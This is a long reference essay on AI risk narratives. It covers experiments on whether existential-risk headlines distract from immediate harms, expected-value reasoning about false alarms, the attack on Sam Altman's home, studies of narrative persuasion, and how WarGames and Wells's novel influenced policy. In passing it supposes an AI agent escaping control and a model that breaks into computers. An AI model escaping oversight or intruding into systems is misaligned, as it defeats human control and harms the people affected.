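*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about benefits, while a control group read none. The items were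 real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in quality of writing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The items about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the items also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings, compared with the control group.

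| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual statistical test by luck even if none were true, so they also report results from a stricter test. The fall of 0.42 narrowly fails that test, and the third study did not reproduce it. The rise of 0.18 is the only change in the table that passes. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

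This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. Years of such headlines might have a different effect. More importantly, a participant can give high ratings to both kinds of harm, whereas a legislature has to divide its time. If a committee holds forty days of hearings a year and spends ten on superintelligence, other subjects lose ten days, unless alarm about superintelligence persuades the committee to add some. No survey of the public can show which happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar reservation about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI do leave documented harms less visible. Somebody would have to count hearings, staff and grants before and after the warnings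 became prominent to settle the matter.

Price thinks this is partly a false choice, because regulators must deal with both kinds of risk and early decisions limit later ones. An office that can demand records from an AI company could use them to investigate a biased hiring system or an escaped agent. But its investigators would still have to decide which case to take first.

### When 98 false alarms in 100 are acceptable

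People often say that a warning was wrong because the disaster never came. But whether they should have acted depends on what they knew beforehand. If p is the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of preventing it, acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

Suppose the probability that an alarm is true, p, is 2 per cent, and the disaster would cost 100 times as much as acting to prevent it. If acting costs C, then acting on a hundred such alarms costs 100C, while ignoring them all leads on average to two disasters, which cost 200C. It is therefore right to act every time, even though about 98 of the 100 alarms will be false.

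Price sums this up as "big bang, low bar". Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. The managers responsible for the space shuttle *Challenger* set the bar too high in 1986, when they overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage the rocket's seals. The shuttle exploded and its crew of seven died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100.

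One objection is that anyone could justify anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that people should rely on experts to dismiss far-fetched alarms, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. But these figures are opinions, and unlike estimates of heart attack risk, they can't be checked against past cases.

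A small chance of harm can also be enough to take a danger seriously without being enough to justify a ban. With a 0.5 per cent chance of a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.5. That justifies an inspection that costs 0.1 and removes the danger, but not a ban that costs 1. Many measures remove only part of a danger, so their expected saving is p × L multiplied by the part they remove. In the original example, a measure that prevented only 40 per cent of the loss would save 0.8C, which is less than its cost of C.

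False alarms can also make people ignore the next warning, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. They allowed for other causes, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they did not measure.

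The rule can include this effect. If each false alarm also does damage T by reducing trust, the expected cost of acting in the first example becomes C + 0.98T. Acting is then right only if T is less than about 1.02C, which is roughly the cost of the precaution itself.

Tornado warnings are an imperfect guide to warnings about AI. A tornado warning covers a specific place and expires within the hour, so everyone soon learns whether it was false. A warning about superintelligence may have no date, so the speaker can't be proved wrong and listeners can't judge the speaker's record. If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning may also look false afterwards.

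The argument over GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, shows how hard it is to classify an alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused it of seeking publicity and of keeping other researchers from checking its work. Its defenders replied that OpenAI had been unsure of the danger and had called the delay an experiment, while newspapers wrote of an AI too dangerous to release.

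OpenAI cannot take much credit for the lack of harm, since two researchers at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August. By the rule above, the delay may still have been reasonable, because waiting nine months for a text generator did the world very little harm. The delay may have done more damage to trust. People can cite GPT-2 as a reason to doubt any company that holds back a model as dangerous, including a developer whose model really can break into other people's computers and who needs the public to believe the warning.

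### Did words cause the attack on Altman's home?

The most serious version of the charge is that alarming language leads to violence. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint cited by Platformer, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. The complaint does not prove what he did or why. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers".

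People soon argued about who had influenced the attacker. In the blog post where he wrote about the Ring, Altman called a recent *New Yorker* investigation of him "incendiary" and wondered about the power of words and narratives. Others blamed people who warn of extinction. Wright reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the "logical outcome" of a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die.

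Only one of these critics relied on evidence about the accused man. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read messages he had posted online and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. Such messages can show what he was thinking about, but not what he would have done without those ideas. The case against the *New Yorker* rests on little more than timing, since the article appeared a few days before the attack.

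Wright thinks nobody is morally responsible for violence they neither advocated nor meant to encourage, but that it is still fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely. If they do, he sees no reason to blame Yudkowsky's arguments more than the belief that rich people are blocking regulation. His example of such a person is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $50 million to a political group that opposes AI rules. Wright presents this as speculation, and it is no better supported than the theories he is answering.

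Krishnan is also wrong to call the violence a "logical outcome". Even someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could not prevent it by attacking one executive, because his company and its competitors would carry on. Platformer calls the violence morally wrong and "completely ineffectual".

Anyone who blames alarming language in general must also blame the industry's own. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". After the attack he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and wrote in the same post that fear of AI was justified.

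## Do frightening stories change what the public thinks?

One man's messages are weak evidence of how frightening language affects everybody else, even if they reveal what drove him. To study that effect, researchers give a story to some people but not to others, then compare what the two groups think afterwards. Narrative persuasion is their term for a change in beliefs or attitudes that comes from following a story.

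### How far a story usually moves people

Stories persuade people on average, but not by much. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled dozens of studies and found that exposure to a story correlated with beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19), intentions (0.17) and behaviour (0.23) that matched it. The behaviour figure comes from only five studies, with fewer than a thousand people in total.

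The correlation for attitudes is 0.19, where 0 would mean the story made no difference and 1 would mean it fully determined people's attitudes. Squaring 0.19 gives 0.036, so whether people followed the story accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in their attitudes. Given one person who followed the story and one who did not, the first would hold the attitude closer to the story's about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the story had no effect.

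*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with more than 24,000 participants. In 63 of them, the comparison group got no story or an unrelated one. The audience's answers moved towards the story's message by 0.24 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. If 100 people who had not seen or heard the story were lined up from least to most in agreement with its message, the average audience member would be level with the 59th.

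The effect was larger in laboratories (0.32), where people have little choice but to sit through the whole thing, than in field experiments (0.11), where conditions are closer to ordinary life. The uncertainty range for the field result includes zero.

An effect of 0.11 could still matter. Suppose 48 per cent of people favour a law, and a film has that effect on everyone who sees it. Support among viewers rises to about 52 per cent, a majority. But if one adult in ten sees the film, national support rises only to 48.4 per cent.

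Rahmani and colleagues also examined 14 comparisons between stories and factual messages with the same content, and found no reliable difference. A frightening film may therefore affect a viewer no more than a frightening lecture would, although the film will reach many more people. Written stories may have even less effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which pools 25 studies, gives a correlation of only 0.063 overall and no significant effect for print. This gives some reason to doubt that Mary Shelley's novel, as opposed to the films of it, is responsible for the public's fear of machines.

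Fifty of the 63 main comparisons in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis were about health or about prejudice against groups such as migrants, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a machine that nobody has encountered. The closest experiments are about weapons.

### Reminding people of killer robots

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person making each decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 paper, which they summarised for the website Good Authority.

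Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views.

Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but answering the film questions first increased opposition only among the keenest fans. When people explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike autonomous weapons mainly because of the characteristics of the weapons themselves.

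They may be right, but nobody in the experiment watched a film. *The Terminator* had been out for about three decades, so any fear it had already caused would show up equally in both halves of the sample. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of a reminder. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With 500 people in each half, a survey will usually detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, but more often than not it will miss one of 0.11, the average in field experiments.

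The result for fans may not show that the films changed their views, because people choose to become fans and may have disliked such weapons anyway. The extra effect of the reminder is harder to explain this way, because the order of the questions did not depend on anyone's taste in films. But researchers who examine enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance, so the finding needs repeating.

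Carpenter reports that support for a campaign against the weapons also stayed the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". She adds that the term does seem to affect how the media cover the campaign. If so, the films may influence editors' choice of headlines more than readers' opinions.

In Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more militarily necessary. By contrast, a reminder of the Terminator did not change most people's opinions in Young and Carpenter's research.

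### A nuclear war on television

More than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The ABC television film shows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before, during and after a nuclear war. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would win them support, and conservatives feared it would. Psychologists and pollsters had a rare chance to study a frightening story that much of the country saw at the same time.

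In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it. Views of armaments and nuclear war did not change, but President Reagan benefited. People seem to have rallied round him, although the campaigners had expected the film to turn them against his arms policy.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the research on the film and cited fourteen papers that found no effect on policy preferences. The researchers questioned national samples, local samples and classes of students, from minutes to months after the broadcast. An earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had also made viewers more anxious without changing their policy preferences.

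The film did change how people pictured a nuclear war. According to Fiske, researchers including the political scientists Feldman and Sigelman found people more pessimistic afterwards about shelters, medical care, food and their own survival. Feldman and Sigelman also found that people thought more about nuclear war, and that less-educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more. Other researchers found that the extra attention faded within several weeks.

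Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that polls about government policy had missed much of the film's effect. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that their own actions could help prevent one. But they were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

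Many of these changes appeared among people who had not watched it. To see why this matters, suppose a survey asks people whether they often think about nuclear war.

| | Before the film | After the film | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched it | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Did not watch it | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

The full table suggests that watching the film made no difference. Viewers were 10 points ahead of non-viewers both before and after the broadcast, and both groups rose 15 points. A researcher who surveyed people only afterwards might have credited the film with the 10-point gap, and one who followed only the viewers would have credited it with the 15-point rise. The film may still have caused the whole rise in both groups, because newspapers and neighbours discussed it for weeks, but other events may have caused it instead. Three days after the broadcast, for example, Soviet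 negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva over new American missiles in Europe.

Fear of nuclear war may also have led to the film, instead of the other way round, because broadcasters have a reason to make films about what already worries their audience. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' sense that nuclear war was close had peaked in 1982 and was declining by the time the film appeared.

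Fiske offers several reasons why policy preferences stayed the same. About 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left few people to convert. People's political views come largely from their social groups and lifelong values, and the film did not discuss policy. Viewers could also interpret the film to fit what they already believed. Gene Levy, a supporter of nuclear deterrence who appeared on a television news programme, said that because he considered the film propaganda, it had not changed his mind.

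Studies disagree about whether *The Day After* made people feel powerless about nuclear war. Fiske reports that the film had no effect on people's sense that they could influence the issue, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found that this sense weakened. The difference matters because Fiske found that antinuclear activists stood out for thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens could prevent it. A film that made people think about nuclear war more but weakened their belief that they could prevent it might leave them worried and inactive. After the film aired, people did telephone antinuclear groups, mainly for information, but they did not flood Congress or the White House with letters.

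Frightening stories could still affect the few people who decide policy. Reagan's reaction to the film is a separate question from the public's, because a president can act on a private worry without waiting for the polls to change.

### A new ice age at the cinema

In the 2004 Hollywood film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a sudden ice age. A research grant listed in the database Grantome paid for national surveys before, during and after the film's release to test whether it would change how Americans thought about climate risk. Anthony Leiserowitz reported on the research in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004).

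The State of SIE, a report on entertainment with a social purpose, highlights a comparison of people who had seen a film about climate change with people who had not. Those who had seen it were more worried about climate change, but they had also chosen to see it, so some of the gap was probably there beforehand. Surveys before the release help with this problem, but they can't remove it unless researchers survey the same people again afterwards. Even a large effect on cinema-goers would have had little effect on national opinion, since most adults didn't see the film at the cinema.

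German researchers found that cinema audiences came out of *The Day After Tomorrow* thinking climate change less likely than before, but more willing to act or to ask for political action. The film's instant ice age may have made climate change seem far-fetched while making it feel more serious. Films about AI could have the same mixed effect. A viewer might leave *The Terminator* more willing to support controls on military AI but less inclined to believe warnings that people could lose control of it.

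### What happens with AI

Most research on stories and AI asks people about the stories they know and their views of AI at the same time, so it can show whether the two go together but not which came first. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), a University of Texas study, used focus groups and an online survey to find out what Americans know about AI and whether entertainment shapes that knowledge. It described the public's knowledge as patchy and found that people who thought films portray AI realistically were more inclined to picture it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people.

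The films could have given people those ideas. But people who already expect a robot apocalypse will also find films about it more realistic, so the survey results would be the same either way. Researchers at the University of Delaware also found a link between science fiction and views of AI, and UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* sensibly presents it as one influence among several.

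An experiment can separate the two explanations, and one used a story from the first section of this reference. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev tested a "Pandora's box" frame, which presents AI as a danger that people may be unable to contain, and a positive frame. Neither had any discernible effect on opinions about AI. The only effect was on emotions, where people unexpectedly felt more positive about AI when the two frames were combined. Perhaps they trusted good news more from a writer who admitted the risks. In their own words, though, many participants still mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from films, so they had these images in mind.

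A frame in a short text is a weak substitute for a two-hour film. Stronger material does have some effect, as when alarming headlines made Hoes and Gilardi's participants think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a more intensive test, in which people answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answer again. The main experiment tests whether describing AI in human terms affects people's opinions. A separate packet, labelled "Doomsday", contains articles about severe, large-scale risks and checks whether a single sitting can change opinions at all. But the articles make their case openly. A story might persuade readers who would argue with an article, or it might have less effect because they know it is made up.

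Experiments that measure support for AI regulation after a film or novel are hard to find. To run one, researchers would have to assign people at random to a film about dangerous AI or an equally gripping film about something else, and question them again some weeks later. About 280 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the average across all the experiments in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis. Detecting the smaller effect typical of field experiments would take roughly 1,250 in each group.

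Researchers studying these stories would also have to ask about more than fear, because a frightened person may want a law against AI or may distrust the government that would write it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a national survey of 1,099 Americans to examine how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. The analysis controls for how often people come across news or stories about AI. This is sensible for studying trust, but it makes the survey less useful for judging the effect of stories. If films increase support for a ban by making AI seem riskier, comparing only people who perceive the same risk would hide that effect.

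Politicians can safely ignore a view that most voters hold but few care about, so it also matters whether stories change how important people think AI is compared with other subjects. Only four of the studies in Rahmani and colleagues' main analysis measured whether a story changed people's priorities, and the results were too imprecise to show an effect. After *The Day After*, people did pay more attention to nuclear war, but only for a few weeks, and a law usually takes much longer than that to pass.

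### What people are able to picture

Stories could also affect people without frightening them, by giving them ready-made pictures of the future. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked for this effect in interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They interviewed 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared, and the other 30 in 2024–25. Each student described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately said what they really expected.

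The students imagined bad futures easily, often with a plot involving uprisings, dictatorships and survivors in hiding. About a third just named a film or series and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, with better hospitals and less housework. One student started from robot vacuum cleaners. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

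Only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven still mentioned it. A student who had never seen *The Terminator* said it had influenced him. This complicates any experiment that compares viewers with non-viewers, because the non-viewers know the story too.

Few students treated the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most believed it exaggerates real problems. They tended to place the most dramatic events 100 to 200 years in the future. A few had come to like AI better because they thought the films portrayed it unfairly. If these students are typical, a film about a machine uprising could even weaken support for regulation, because people might see no need for a law now against something they think is at least a century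 away. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film.

The interviews are better evidence of the gap than of its cause. Vicsek and Pinter blame a shortage of detailed, hopeful stories, but trouble may be easier to describe than contentment on any subject. One student made this point, saying that a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama. Asking the same students to imagine a very good and a very bad future for farming, which Hollywood has covered much less, would help separate the two explanations. The sample is also small and comes from one city. Vicsek and Pinter's concern that the gap limits democratic debate is an inference, since they did not study any debates.

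The second group of students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. These were different students, and much else had changed by then, but the shift makes sense if people turn to films when they have no better source of information. According to Fiske, young and politically inexperienced viewers also learned the most from *The Day After*. Films may therefore have less influence on people's views of current AI as more of them use it at work, but nobody will have experience of superintelligence to correct what they see in films.

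Some people hope to close the gap with better stories. Scientific American reports that a growing number of AI experts want fiction to help people imagine futures in which algorithms do not destroy the planet. The Future of Life Institute, whose staff complained about pictures of the Terminator, has run contests for stories set in a plausible and pleasant 2045. Such stories might well help people describe a future they want, but the experiments on persuasion give less reason to expect them to change many votes.

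### How dark are the films?

One of the Budapest students said that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control. Andrew Maynard, who writes about technology and society, reviewed 169 films from 1927 to 2026 in which AI is central to the plot. In Future of Being Human's *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, he reports that 32 per cent show a dystopian future, one substantially worse than the present. In 22 per cent life carries on much as now, and in 12 per cent it gradually improves. The dystopian share has fallen over time.

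The figure of 32 per cent leaves out some of the darkest films, because Maynard puts those in which AI defeats, displaces or wipes out humanity in a separate category, "supersession". He also classifies the future a film shows separately from how it portrays the AI. A film about a murderous robot in an otherwise normal town could therefore count as life carrying on, and he did find dangerous AI in films he classified that way.

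Maynard calls the categories subjective, and someone else might classify many of the films differently. He says the work is not yet good enough to publish as a study. He did it with help from Claude, an AI model he describes as a "not-always-reliable research assistant".

Even a perfect count would treat every film alike, whatever the size of its audience. If three dark films out of ten are each seen by 50 million people, and the other seven by two million each, only 30 per cent of the films are dark, but they account for 91 per cent of the viewing. Maynard recognises the problem. The Budapest students kept returning to a few titles, such as *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, and what they remembered was much darker than Maynard's list. His count is still a useful correction to the idea that film-makers can imagine only dark stories about AI, though fewer people seem to remember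 the cheerful ones.

### Do Japan's robots make Japan less afraid?

If stories shape opinion, countries whose stories show friendlier machines should view AI more favorably. People who make this argument usually mention *Astro Boy*, the comic Osamu Tezuka began in 1952 about a kind and brave robot child. Others say that Buddhist and Daoist traditions in China distinguish less sharply between people and other things, which makes an intelligent machine less threatening. The collection *Imagining AI* (2023) starts from the premise that cultures picture intelligent machines in different ways. International surveys usually find that people in China are more hopeful about AI than Americans are.

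The stories themselves don't divide neatly by country. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son, rejects him when he fails to grow, and sells him to a circus, which is close to the plot of *Frankenstein* with a more forgiving creature. Among the five countries and regions Maynard compares, American films about AI are the least dystopian, and Japan's are darker. If a country's films as a whole determined its opinions, Americans would be the most optimistic about AI. Hollywood films also reach audiences around the world. The students Vicsek and Pinter studied mentioned no Hungarian science fiction, and Vicsek and Pinter cite cross-national research that found Western influence worldwide, with distinct local traditions mainly in certain Asian countries.

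Countries also differ in many ways besides their stories. In a country where incomes have risen quickly, people have seen new technology arrive along with better housing and food, and may reasonably expect the next technology to improve their lives too. In a poorer country, the alternative to medical advice from an AI system may be no doctor at all, which makes the system's mistakes easier to accept.

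Attitudes to AI can differ between two countries because living standards have risen for more people in one than in the other. Suppose that in both countries, 70 per cent of people whose living standards have risen a lot welcome AI, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. If four-fifths of the population have seen such a rise in the first country but only one-fifth in the second, then 64 per cent of people in the first country welcome AI and 46 per cent in the second. A commentator could credit the whole 18-point gap to comic books, although stories played no part in it.

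Trust in government also matters, because people who expect the state to keep companies under control have less reason to fear what the companies build. Surveys can overstate that trust where criticising official policy is risky, since some people will give pollsters the answer the government would like. China's leaders strongly promote AI, so hopeful answers about it there may partly reflect this caution.

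Statistical adjustments are of limited help. An international survey may include many thousands of people, but it covers only a few dozen countries, and a storytelling tradition belongs to a whole country. Income, growth, trust and popular culture vary together across those countries, which makes their effects hard to separate. Opinion may also influence the stories, since a public that already likes robots will buy more comics about friendly ones.

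Comparisons within a country would be more convincing than comparisons between countries. If the *Astro Boy* television series reached some Japanese towns years later than others for technical reasons, researchers could compare people who grew up with it and people who didn't but who lived under the same government and in the same economy.

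## Did novels and films change policy on earlier technologies?

A film that changes few voters' minds could still change policy if the president watches it. Ronald Reagan watched two films about nuclear war in 1983, and people have credited one with a directive on computer security and the other with his turn towards arms control. Novels about atomic bombs, engineered viruses and asteroids are also said to have influenced policy. The evidence is usually an anecdote in which a powerful person reads or watches something and then acts, which leaves open whether that person would have acted anyway.

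### Four checks

Process tracing means testing a claimed cause of a decision by following the documents, meetings and timing that would link the cause to the decision. For a story, this involves four checks.

One way to check whether a story influenced a policy decision is to find out if the decision-maker knew the story beforehand. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this kind of check a hoop test. Failing it rules out the claim of influence, but passing isn't enough to prove it, because a president could see a film and later sign a related order without the film having affected the decision.

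Historians can also check whether documents of the time mention the story. A mention is much stronger evidence than silence, since officials seldom cite films in government papers. Suppose a historian initially puts the chance that a film influenced a directive at 30 per cent. Suppose the papers would mention the film 20 per cent of the time if it did, and 2 per cent of the time if it did not. Finding a mention raises the chance to 81 per cent, while finding none lowers it only to 26 per cent. A diary or a letter is better evidence than a memoir, because people embellish their anecdotes over the years.

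The match between the measure and the story's lesson also matters. If a film portrays one danger and the law addresses a different one, the law probably had another source.

The hardest thing to establish is whether other causes would have produced the measure without the story. Nobody can observe what policymakers would have done in 1983 without that year's films. The story's influence may also be partial, since it can bring a decision forward by a year or change its details without being the reason for it.

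### WarGames and the president's question

In *WarGames*, released in American cinemas on 3 June 1983, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer. The armed forces have given this computer control of their nuclear missiles because some officers might refuse to launch them. The boy thinks he is playing a game and nearly starts a war.

Reagan watched the film at Camp David that weekend. *Dark Territory* (2016), Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, describes a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen on 8 June. According to the extract in MEL Magazine, Reagan put down his index cards, retold the plot, and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, looked into it and replied, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think," according to a passage from Kaplan's book quoted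 in MIT Technology Review (2016).

In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking service, in charge of protecting sensitive government computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy in Washington".

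The timing fits. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft of the directive with a covering note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, 82 days after Reagan asked his question. It received a draft prepared by the NSA that extended the old policy to "automated information systems", meaning computers. The note's author warned a superior that this significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

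Within three months of a film about a vulnerable computer, officials were adding computers to a policy that had been about telecommunications. This is good circumstantial evidence for Kaplan's account, but the note does not explain why de Graffenreid convened the group, and neither it nor the draft mentions the film. The link between the president's question and the rewrite therefore depends on Kaplan's book, published 33 years later. The link is plausible because a president's question gives officials a reason to hurry, but a memo ordering the rewrite because of Reagan's question would be much better evidence.

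*WarGames* warns that outsiders can telephone their way into important computers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the directive as Reagan signed it, addresses a similar danger and initially focuses on computers connected to telecommunications lines. It names foreign governments, then terrorists and criminals, as the intruders, and doesn't mention teenagers. The film also warns against letting a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons, which is much closer to present-day fears about AI, but the released text of the directive doesn't address that danger.

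Other causes also contributed. In 1967, when the military was preparing the network that grew into the internet, the computer scientist Willis Ware, of the research organisation RAND, had warned about the danger of putting information "on-line". He later advised the writers of *WarGames*, MIT Technology Review reports. Reagan was therefore getting from the film a warning that a government adviser had given 16 years earlier. The Defense Department already had a computer security centre, and the NSA had obvious reasons to want more authority.

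The film probably helped most by prompting Reagan's question, which led to a new policy only because of Vessey's answer and the NSA's draft. The film's influence on later policy was also limited. Many in Congress disliked giving a military intelligence agency so much power over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave most of the responsibility for those computers to the National Bureau of Standards.

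### WarGames in Congress

Congress passed its first major law against computer crime in October 1984. Berris (2020), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, a guide for members of Congress, writes that by many accounts the history of the law "begins with a movie". He points out that a 1984 House report refers to *WarGames* in explaining why the country needed such a law. The papers on the directive contain no similar mention.

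It shows that the drafters found the film useful, but they had started work before it came out. Berris traces congressional interest in computer crime to at least the 1970s. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing held on an earlier bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film's release. The Congressional Research Service had also written a 241-page overview of computer security by February 1983.

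In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that real hackers, a group of young people from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and a New York cancer hospital, among others. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) describes the hearings that followed, where a subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames* and questioned one of the group, 17-year-old Neal Patrick. He said that many computers still used the passwords printed in the manufacturer's manual, and that he had begun to question the ethics of what he was doing once the FBI came to his door. The hackers had created an account at Los Alamos so that they could get back in, and named it "Joshua" after the password in the film.

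The subcommittee only partly adopted the film's view of the problem. Willis Ware testified that in business the great danger came from people with permission to use the system. In its report, the subcommittee likewise found that employees were a greater threat than hackers, despite the attention hackers received, and recommended better training and security checks for staff.

The 1984 law made it a crime to obtain national security secrets or financial records through unauthorised access to a computer, or to trespass in a government computer and use or alter the information there. It could have applied to the hero of *WarGames*, but this is weak evidence that the film shaped the law, because the 414s, a group of Milwaukee hackers, had done much the same thing. *Computer Crime Update* (Bloombecker, 1986) says both the film and the hackers drew attention to computer crime, which seems right.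 The film gave congressmen a well-known example, and may have sped up the passage of a bill that had been waiting for years.

### Szilard reads Wells

The earliest case, and one of the best documented, involves one scientist's choices rather than a law. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists learn to release the energy in atoms, countries destroy each other's cities with "atomic bombs", and the survivors set up a world government. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. The following year, in London, he worked out that if an atom released two neutrons after absorbing one, the process could spread from atom to atom in a chain reaction.

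Szilard applied for patents on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He recalled that he understood what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". A letter supports his memory. In March 1934 he sent part of Wells's novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst and suggested that the novelist's forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'. He had read the novel before he had the idea, and secrecy was a sensible response to its warning. He might have been just as careful without Wells, since any physicist could work out that a chain reaction would release enormous energy, but few of his colleagues wanted secrecy in the 1930s.

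Wells's novel may have made Szilard quicker to see the danger of atomic bombs, but it explains very little about why Roosevelt listened or why the United States decided to build one. In 1939 Szilard helped to write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that told President Roosevelt such bombs might be possible. The letter discusses recent experiments, supplies of uranium and German interest in them, and it does not mention Wells. German chemists had by then split the uranium atom, and the fear that Hitler would get a bomb first was reason enough for a government to investigate. Wells's lesson, that atomic weapons would force countries to give up their sovereignty, gave a government little reason to build one quickly.

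### Reagan and The Day After

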